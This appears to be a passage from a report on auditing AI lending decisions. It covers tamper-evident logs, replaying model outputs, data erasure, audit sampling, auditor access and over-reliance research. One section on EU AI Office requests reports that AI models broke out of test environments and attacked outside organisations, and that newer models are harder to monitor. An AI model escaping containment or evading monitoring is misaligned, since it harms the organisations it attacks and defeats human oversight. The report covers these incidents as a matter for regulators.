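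A system responds more slowly if it waits for each record to be stored. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the difference with a prototype that issues a signed receipt for each record. The median time was 0.14 milliseconds when the prototype replied before the record had safely reached the disk, and 16 milliseconds when it waited. Waiting limited the prototype to about 240 records a second. At that rate, a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a day could store them all in about seven minutes.

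The receipt shows whether the record was safely stored. A lender could send a copy of the receipt to the borrower, who could later use it to demand the matching record.

| System | Test conditions | Time | Alterations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave (Nakrani) | 10,000 events for timing, on one processor core | 22 microseconds per event | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | 10,000 artificial events, on one Apple computer | 48 microseconds per event (median) | All, at ten positions for each of four attacks |
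| Signed receipts (Beshane) | 2,048-byte prompts, four parallel workers, on one Apple computer | 16 milliseconds per record (median), including the wait for the disk | No detection rate reported |
| Janus (Arslan) | Completed loans of four steps each, on one laptop | 136–162 milliseconds added per loan (median) | No detection rate reported |
| Separate record (Dai and colleagues) | 84 coding runs | Not reported | 64 of 66 |

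These delays are small compared with the language model's running time, which was more than a second per application in Arslan's test. They would matter more in a system that makes thousands of decisions a second.

The detection rates measure different things. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted and inserted entries 500 times each, then ran the check. A hash chain catches such changes by design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. Nakrani assumes that the original entries were honest and that nobody recalculates the whole chain after changing it. Dai and colleagues' test is harder because their check had to find each change without a hash chain, by comparing the altered record with the separate one.

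Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each layer of protection separately. Their hash chain alone missed changes to the last entry, since no later entry depended on it. Adding a hash tree fixed that. Neither layer detected a second, internally consistent version of the log, which someone might show to a different auditor. Only a comparison with the published hashes revealed it.

Arslan's checking program once had a similar weakness, because it didn't detect when someone cut the latest records off the end of the log. He also killed the process that writes the log 81,033 times over 72 hours and found no damaged logs. But when he shut down the main process while it was writing and switched to its backup copy, one of 40 confirmed records was missing. For payments, a lender may want to wait until a second machine has also stored the record.

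### Reconstructing and repeating a decision

An investigator can reconstruct a decision by working out what happened from the stored record, or repeat it by running the system again on the same inputs. For the scorecard, both give the same result, because the same four facts always add up to 500 points.

A language model may give a different answer when it repeats a task because it usually chooses each token partly at random. Engineers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the random seed. Small differences can remain because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding 0.8 once gives 101. A vendor's servers may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which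 one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

Arslan reran 50 applications through the first stage of his system with the same prompt, temperature and seed, and one output differed. The model ran on a vendor's servers, and he had not verified that the service used the seed or kept the same model version, so the cause is uncertain.

Janus therefore stores the model's output and uses the stored copy during replay. Every later step follows fixed rules, so an auditor can recalculate it exactly. In the run with six excessive approvals, all 178 recorded decisions by the control rules came out the same on replay. The replay does not show whether the model would approve the same loans again.

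Repeating the model's step still helps to judge how reliable the original answer was. When Arslan ran ten applications under five seeds each, the model approved one of them under some seeds and declined it under others. If the model approves a refused borrower in 20 of 50 repeats, the record of her refusal is still accurate, but the lender has good reason to review the refusal.

Repeating a decision also requires access to the same model, as do faithfulness tests on altered applications. A vendor may withdraw that model before the period for complaints ends, so a lender that rents its model should run the tests on a sample of cases while it still has access, and store the results.

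### Keeping records and erasing personal data

The GDPR generally requires companies to delete personal data that they no longer need. If the lender deleted a record from a simple hash chain, nobody could recalculate that record's hash, and the log would appear damaged.

The lender can avoid this by keeping personal data outside the chain. It encrypts each record under its own key, stores it in a separate database, and puts only the record's hash in the log. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the record and destroys the key, which also makes any backup copies unreadable. The hash stays, so the chain can still pass its checks. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses this method in a system that controls what AI agents may do, clearing the encrypted contents of an entry without removing the entry.

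Beshane warns that hashing does not keep easily guessed data confidential. If the log contained a hash of the number of missed payments, anyone could hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matched. The lender can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the data before hashing it, storing that number with the record and deleting both together.

The lender also has to destroy the right key. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the key for each event comes from a key shared by a whole batch. The operator has to destroy or replace the batch key, because a deleted event key can be recalculated from it. The researchers add that whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR depends partly on whether the remaining information can be linked to a person. A log should therefore use random case numbers instead of names or customer numbers.

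The borrower cannot always insist on early deletion, because the GDPR exempts data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. Once the lender has erased a record, it can show that the log held a decision at that place, but nobody can reconstruct the decision. The lender should therefore pause deletion for any decision that someone has complained about.

### Storage and lasting signatures

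Storage is cheap for records of this kind. A lender that makes 100,000 decisions a day and stores 4 KB for each needs

100,000 × 4 KB × 183 days ≈ 73 GB

for the six months that the AI Act sets as a minimum, and about 300 GB for the 25 months under Regulation B. An ordinary laptop could hold either. But 4 KB is enough only for the form, versions, hashes and short texts. With 2 MB of scanned documents per application, six months of records would take about 37 TB, which a company can still store without difficulty.

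Signatures are harder to preserve because someone may need to check them years later. If the signature method can be broken by then, a forger could write a false log with a seemingly valid signature from 2026.

This risk became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that both had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US agency NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Three days before the announcement, eight technology companies had used Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) to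 back the US government's call for a faster switch.

A lender can protect its logs without knowing which methods are affected. Beshane's prototype and Janus both use Ed25519, a common signature method that a large quantum computer could break in any case. New logging systems should make the signature method easy to replace and support a post-quantum one from the start.

A signature made with ML-DSA, a newer NIST standard, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Signing every 4 KB record separately would therefore increase storage by about 60%. Signing one root hash for each batch of 1,000 records makes the extra space negligible.

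For an existing log, the lender can sign the latest hash with a post-quantum method and have an outside service timestamp it. Because that hash depends on every earlier record, one signature covers the whole log. The lender has to do this while people can still trust the old signatures. If it waits longer, readers could not tell whether someone had replaced the log before the lender signed it again.

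## Auditing the finished system

An auditor can use a lender's logs, lineage records and saved explanations to check whether the system works as the lender says. This audit is broader than the model validation that US bank supervisors recommend in SR 26-2 because it also covers the source data, the staff's work and the letters applicants receive.

Suppose a lender used scorecard version 5 to decide 18,200 loan applications in a year and now asks an outside auditor to examine them. The audit has eight steps.

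| Step | What the auditor does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claims | Agrees with the lender on the exact wording, the records and the test | No obtainable record could prove the claim wrong |
| 2. Obtain access | Gets the records, the stored model versions and permission to run them | The lender withholds something that a claim depends on |
| 3. Sample decisions | Draws cases at random from a complete list | The lender picks or replaces cases |
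| 4. Reconstruct them | Rebuilds each decision from its record | An item is missing, or the score or outcome differs |
| 5. Test the explanations | Changes the stated facts and reruns the model | The effect differs from the explanation by more than the agreed tolerance |
| 6. Trace the data | Follows each damaging fact back to whoever reported it | Nobody can name the source, or the source contradicts the entry |
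| 7. Look for omissions | Compares the log with records that the lender does not write | An outside record shows a decision that the log lacks |
| 8. Report | Gives a verdict on each claim, with the evidence and its limits | The report presents an untested claim as confirmed |

### Claims that an auditor can check

An auditor cannot test a statement like "our lending is transparent", because no record could prove it wrong. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The idea comes from accounting, where a practitioner accepts an assurance job only if the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

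Suppose the lender states that an employee reviews every refusal. The auditor could rewrite this as "in 2026, an employee with authority to overturn the decision opened the applicant's credit report before each refusal letter went out", then check it against the document system's log of who opens each file and the mail system's log of each letter. The new claim is narrower than the original, since an employee can open a report without reading it. Zhao accepts this limit because no log can show what an approver understood.

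The auditor can find that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent sent an email with no surviving record of approval, but the company had lost that hour's approval log while moving its data. The auditor cannot conclude that nobody approved the email, so the verdict is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate finding, because otherwise a company could benefit from losing inconvenient records.

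Zhao does not discuss sampling, though an audit of thousands of decisions usually depends on it. One exception in a sample disproves a claim about every refusal, but a sample with no exceptions does not prove it. An auditor who cannot check all 18,200 decisions should agree on a claim that allows for some exceptions, such as "the lender can reconstruct at least 99% of its logged decisions".

### How much access an auditor needs

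An auditor who can only query a system can submit invented applications and look at the results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Thirty yes-or-no facts can form more than a billion applications, so a rule that harms only people with an unusual combination of facts could easily go unnoticed. Queries also reveal little about the cause of a fault, and explanation methods that rely on them can mislead, as the experiments on fooling LIME and SHAP showed.

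An auditor who can examine the model's internals can run stronger tests. The auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, and can train a copy of the model further to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns. For the lender's scorecard, the auditor only needs to read the list of points.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information beyond the model itself, such as its training data, code, documentation and internal test results. For a lender, this information may matter more than the model's internals, because no test of the model can show whether an employee opened the credit report on 9 June.

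| Access | What the auditor of the lender can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing a fact changes the decision | Past cases, and whether customers face the same version |
| Records | Past decisions, versions, sources and human reviews | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Model internals | Rules that ordinary queries would rarely trigger | What staff did with the results |
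| A place inside the company | How people really work, and which other records exist | Whatever colleagues and managers keep from the auditor |

Companies object that wider access could leak trade secrets or personal data. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work through a restricted remote connection or on the company's premises, under a legal duty of confidentiality.

Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, and EU law does not require an outside audit before the system goes on the market. Verma and colleagues describe the independent organisations, called notified bodies, that assess certain other systems, such as biometric ones. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 74 will allow authorities to demand a system's documentation and its training, validation and test data. They can demand the source code only if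 they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

In late 2026, Anthropic was one of two AI companies that voluntarily let outside assessors work inside them. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom supervisors station in banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

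OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect because examiners get their access from the law, while these assessors get it from the company they assess, which also influences what readers see. A redaction might hide only a server's address or the one test that the model failed. Readers could judge the redactions better if each report stated how many passages the company had removed and what kind of information they contained. Although the assessors study the risks of advanced general models rather than decisions about individuals, a lender could invite an auditor in on similar terms.

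### Drawing the sample

The lender's auditor draws 300 of the 18,200 decisions at random and manages to reconstruct all of them. If p is the share of decisions in the whole set that would fail, the chance of drawing 300 good ones is about

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1% of the decisions were faulty, a sample of 300 would contain no faulty ones with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make a clean sample even less likely. An auditor who finds no faults in the sample can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Up to about 180 of the 18,200 decisions could still be faulty.

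This limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size for a sample with no failures, and it rises if the auditor finds any.

| Decisions sampled | Failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

This arithmetic doesn't apply if the lender chooses the cases. Suppose 5% of its decisions, or 910, are faulty. A random sample of 300 would have about a 1 in 5 million chance of missing all of them, but the lender could hand over 300 of the 17,290 good ones. A clean result would then prove only that those 300 decisions, 1.6% of the total, are good.

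The lender could also distort a random sample. If it knew the chosen numbers in advance, it could repair those records or leave bad cases off the list. It should therefore give the auditor a hash of the full list before the auditor generates the random numbers. The auditor has to count missing files as failures. If the lender can't find six of the 300 files, the upper limit is about 3.9%. An auditor who accepted six replacements might report no failures and a limit of 1%.

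A sample of all decisions may include too few of a rare kind to assess it well. Suppose employees overrode the scorecard in 2% of cases. The 300 sampled decisions would include about six overrides, and six without faults would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among overrides. The auditor should sample overrides separately, and 60 without faults would lower that limit to about 5%. Complaints are also worth checking because they can point to faults, but the auditor has to exclude them from the estimated failure rate because people who complain are not a random sample.

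### From the decision back to its sources

To reconstruct a decision, the auditor runs the recorded model version on the recorded inputs and compares the result with the stored one. A match doesn't prove the score was right. In the Equifax case, the faulty server would have produced the same low score again. Its fault lasted about three weeks, so a random sample of 300 from a full year would have included about 18 affected scores. An auditor would have had to recalculate the date-based facts from the original entries with separate software to notice them. In the loan case, the auditor can count the missed payments in the twelve months before 9 June by hand.

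The auditor then tests the explanation in the letter the applicant received, since a newly generated one might differ. The auditor, not the lender, should choose which facts to change, and the two should agree on the tolerance beforehand. Only refused applicants receive these letters. If 120 of the 300 sampled decisions are refusals and every explanation passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 passes would give.

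Such reruns also suit auditors who are not programmers, because an auditor can change one fact and look at the new score without using LIME or SHAP. Damen and colleagues, who work at a consultancy, point out that programming is not a core skill of internal auditors. Of the two methods, they rate LIME as easier to set up and its charts as clearer.

Next, the auditor traces the facts that lowered each score. The borrower's false missed payment is hard to find because the lender's file, the credit agency's database and the creditor's upload all contain the same mistake. Only the creditor's own accounts show that the missed payment was someone else's. The auditor should ask creditors to confirm a sample of entries, as financial auditors ask a company's customers and banks to confirm balances. The refused applicants can also help, because their bank statements show what they paid and when.

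### Missing decisions and the final report

An auditor cannot find unlogged decisions by sampling the log. Zhao explains that accounting standards distinguish whether recorded events happened from whether every event was recorded. To check for missing decisions, the auditor compares the log with records from the credit agency and the mail system.

For example, the credit agency might have billed the lender for 18,260 reports, while the lender's log contains 18,200 decisions. The lender shows that 45 of the other 60 applicants withdrew, but the mail system has refusal letters for the remaining 15, so the log is incomplete. The 300 reconstructed cases still support a claim about logged decisions, but they provide no evidence about those 15.

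The report might contain these findings (all invented):

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The lender can reconstruct at least 99% of logged decisions | 300 of 300 random cases | Supported, with 95% confidence |
| An authorised employee opened the credit report before every refusal | Nobody opened it in 4 of 120 cases | Contradicted |
| The log contains every decision | 15 refusal letters have no matching record | Contradicted |
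| Every missed payment that counted against an applicant was real | Creditors confirmed the entries in 70 of 90 cases and did not reply about the rest | Undecidable |

Zhao recommends that an auditor who finds a question undecidable name the record that would have settled it. In this audit, the missing record is the creditors' accounts for the other 20 cases. The auditor should also report who drew the sample and what access the auditor had. An overall grade such as "94% compliant" would hide the 15 missing decisions, which may be the ones the lender least wanted anyone to see.

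### The EU AI Office's requests for evidence

The lender's auditor depends on the lender's cooperation, but a regulator can compel a company to answer. On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to demand information and access to those models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

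Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Until then, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative. Providers whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked the companies how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of them had not published the required summary of their training data.

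A second round in October concerned specific incidents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic had reported that one of its models reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk reported that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

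By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Euronews raised the same question in its first report on the investigation, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

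This case shows why a legal power to request information is useful, since voluntary documents had not been enough. A company that ignores a request receives another, and can be fined if it ignores that one too. But its answer is still its own account. The AI Office could check part of that account against the logs of the organisations that the models attacked. Those logs could expose an attack that the company left out, but couldn't rule out attacks on organisations that never noticed them.

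The Office needs its own tests or evaluators it can trust for that. An open letter that Uuk describes urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as computing power and test results. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of a workshop on who should be allowed to do such work.

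### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An audit should also test the people who supervise a system. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on them to notice and reverse the system's errors. Explanations are partly meant to help them do so, but experiments show that people often still miss the errors.

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge why patients in written cases had acute breathing failure. The clinicians worked on two cases without AI and then on six with AI predictions. Three of the predictions came from a normal model and three from a deliberately biased one that, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

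| Change from the clinicians' accuracy without AI (73.0%) | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased model highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which could have warned the clinicians. But showing the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study used written cases and an old type of explanation, so the result does not show that explanations are ineffective in general.

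A better explanation can help a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of skin lesions with help from an AI that explained its diagnoses through features dermatologists look for. The doctors' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with these explanations than with an AI that gave none. In an earlier study by the group, with 116 clinicians, explanations increased confidence and trust but did not clearly improve accuracy over plain AI advice.

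Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues gave 308 people answers from a language model, some of them wrong. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. For a lender, this is evidence for showing staff the passage behind each fact instead of a fluent summary.

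General training in AI does not eliminate over-reliance, which means accepting advice that is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured over-reliance in 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half received correct advice from a language model on six cases, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. The trial was small and did not compare different explanations.

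Reviews also give little reason to expect much from explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and adding explanations made no significant difference. Atf and Lewis (2025) reviewed 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* and found a moderate link between explanations and trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

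### Designs that reduce over-reliance

An explanation helps most when checking it is easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with 731 people who used an AI's advice to solve mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route quick to check. When checking took as much effort as solving the maze, people tended to accept the advice. The hospital clinicians had the same problem, because a heat map shows which areas influenced a model's output but gives a doctor nothing specific to verify. An employee can verify a reason such as "two missed payments" by opening the credit report.

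Another approach is to make people think before they see an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people as they chose healthier ingredients for meals. One design made participants decide first, another made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than ordinary explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. People liked them less, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

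A lender that adopts such a design also has to count the correct recommendations that staff reverse. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Under the old design, staff reverse 15 of the wrong ones and 40 of the correct ones, which leaves 75 wrong decisions. Under the new design, they reverse 30 wrong ones and 80 correct ones, which leaves 100. Staff catch twice as many errors under the new design, but more of the final decisions are wrong, and both designs do worse than the system alone, which would have made 50 errors. The new design might still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much more harmful than the ones it adds.

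An auditor can measure how well human reviewers catch a system's errors by planting known ones. At a lender, for example, the auditor might mix 60 test applications with wrong recommendations into the staff's normal work and count how many recommendations they reverse. The lender has to intercept those cases before anyone sends a letter or pays out a loan. The auditor also needs a random sample of normal cases to see how often staff reverse correct recommendations. Logged review times can suggest that a review was hasty, but they don't measure whether reviewers catch errors.

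### Performance tests and the person refused

If explanations help so little, organisations might do better to spend the effort on testing. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody fully understands why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use both drugs because trials and experience show that they work, whereas plausible theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong. London would judge an AI system the same way, by its proven accuracy at a specific task.

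In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that a heat map may mark the right part of a lung without showing which feature the model used there. The doctor then has to guess, and tends to assume it was the feature a doctor would have used. They recommend thorough validation as a more direct safeguard, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and for checking a model as a whole. The *JAMA* trial later supported their doubts about heat maps.

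Performance tests do reveal faults that no explanation of a single decision would show. Damen and colleagues tested their credit model on 200 loans.

| | Model predicted repayment | Model predicted default |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower repaid | 127 | 38 |
| Borrower defaulted | 14 | 21 |

The model was right in 148 cases, or 74%. Predicting that everyone would repay would have been right in 165 cases, or 82.5%. The model could still be useful, since it found 21 of the 35 defaults and a default may cost the lender more than a lost customer. But a lender that looked only at convincing explanations of individual predictions might never learn that 38 of the 59 people the model predicted would default had repaid.

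Performance figures need auditing too. Zhao examined rules for spotting AI agents with more permissions than they need. The rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.411 on one data source and 0.961 on another. Flagging every agent would have scored 0.601. An auditor should therefore ask for results by group and compare them with those of a trivial rule.

The performance-first argument is weaker in lending than in medicine. A doctor can often find out later whether a patient had pneumonia, but a lender can't tell whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid unless it approves a few at random or obtains data from other lenders. Its system could therefore do very well in tests while wrongly refusing many people.

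Knowing the exact error rate would not help a borrower contest a decision. From it, each of the 59 people in the table who the model predicted would default could learn that 38 of them repaid, but not whether she was one of the 38. The borrower whose record wrongly shows a missed payment needs to know which fact counted against her and where it came from. A model with 99% accuracy could still reject her because of that entry, and the rejection might not count as an error when the model's accuracy is measured.

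Experiments provide less evidence that explanations help people contest decisions than that they fail to help professionals catch errors. Most of these trials tested people using an AI system's advice, not people harmed by a decision. In an actual case, access to the reasons showed CK that the credit agency had described a different result from the one behind her refusal. She could not have learned this from an overall accuracy figure. By contrast, the statistical audit of the Apple Card examined nearly 400,000 applications to answer a question about discrimination that an explanation given to any one customer could not have settled.

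London and Ghassemi's group are therefore right that an explanation cannot replace tests before a hospital or lender adopts a system, but the person affected may still need one. The strongest evidence against explanations concerns reasons that a busy professional could hardly check. When a lender cites a missed payment, however, a borrower can check it against her bank statement in a few minutes.
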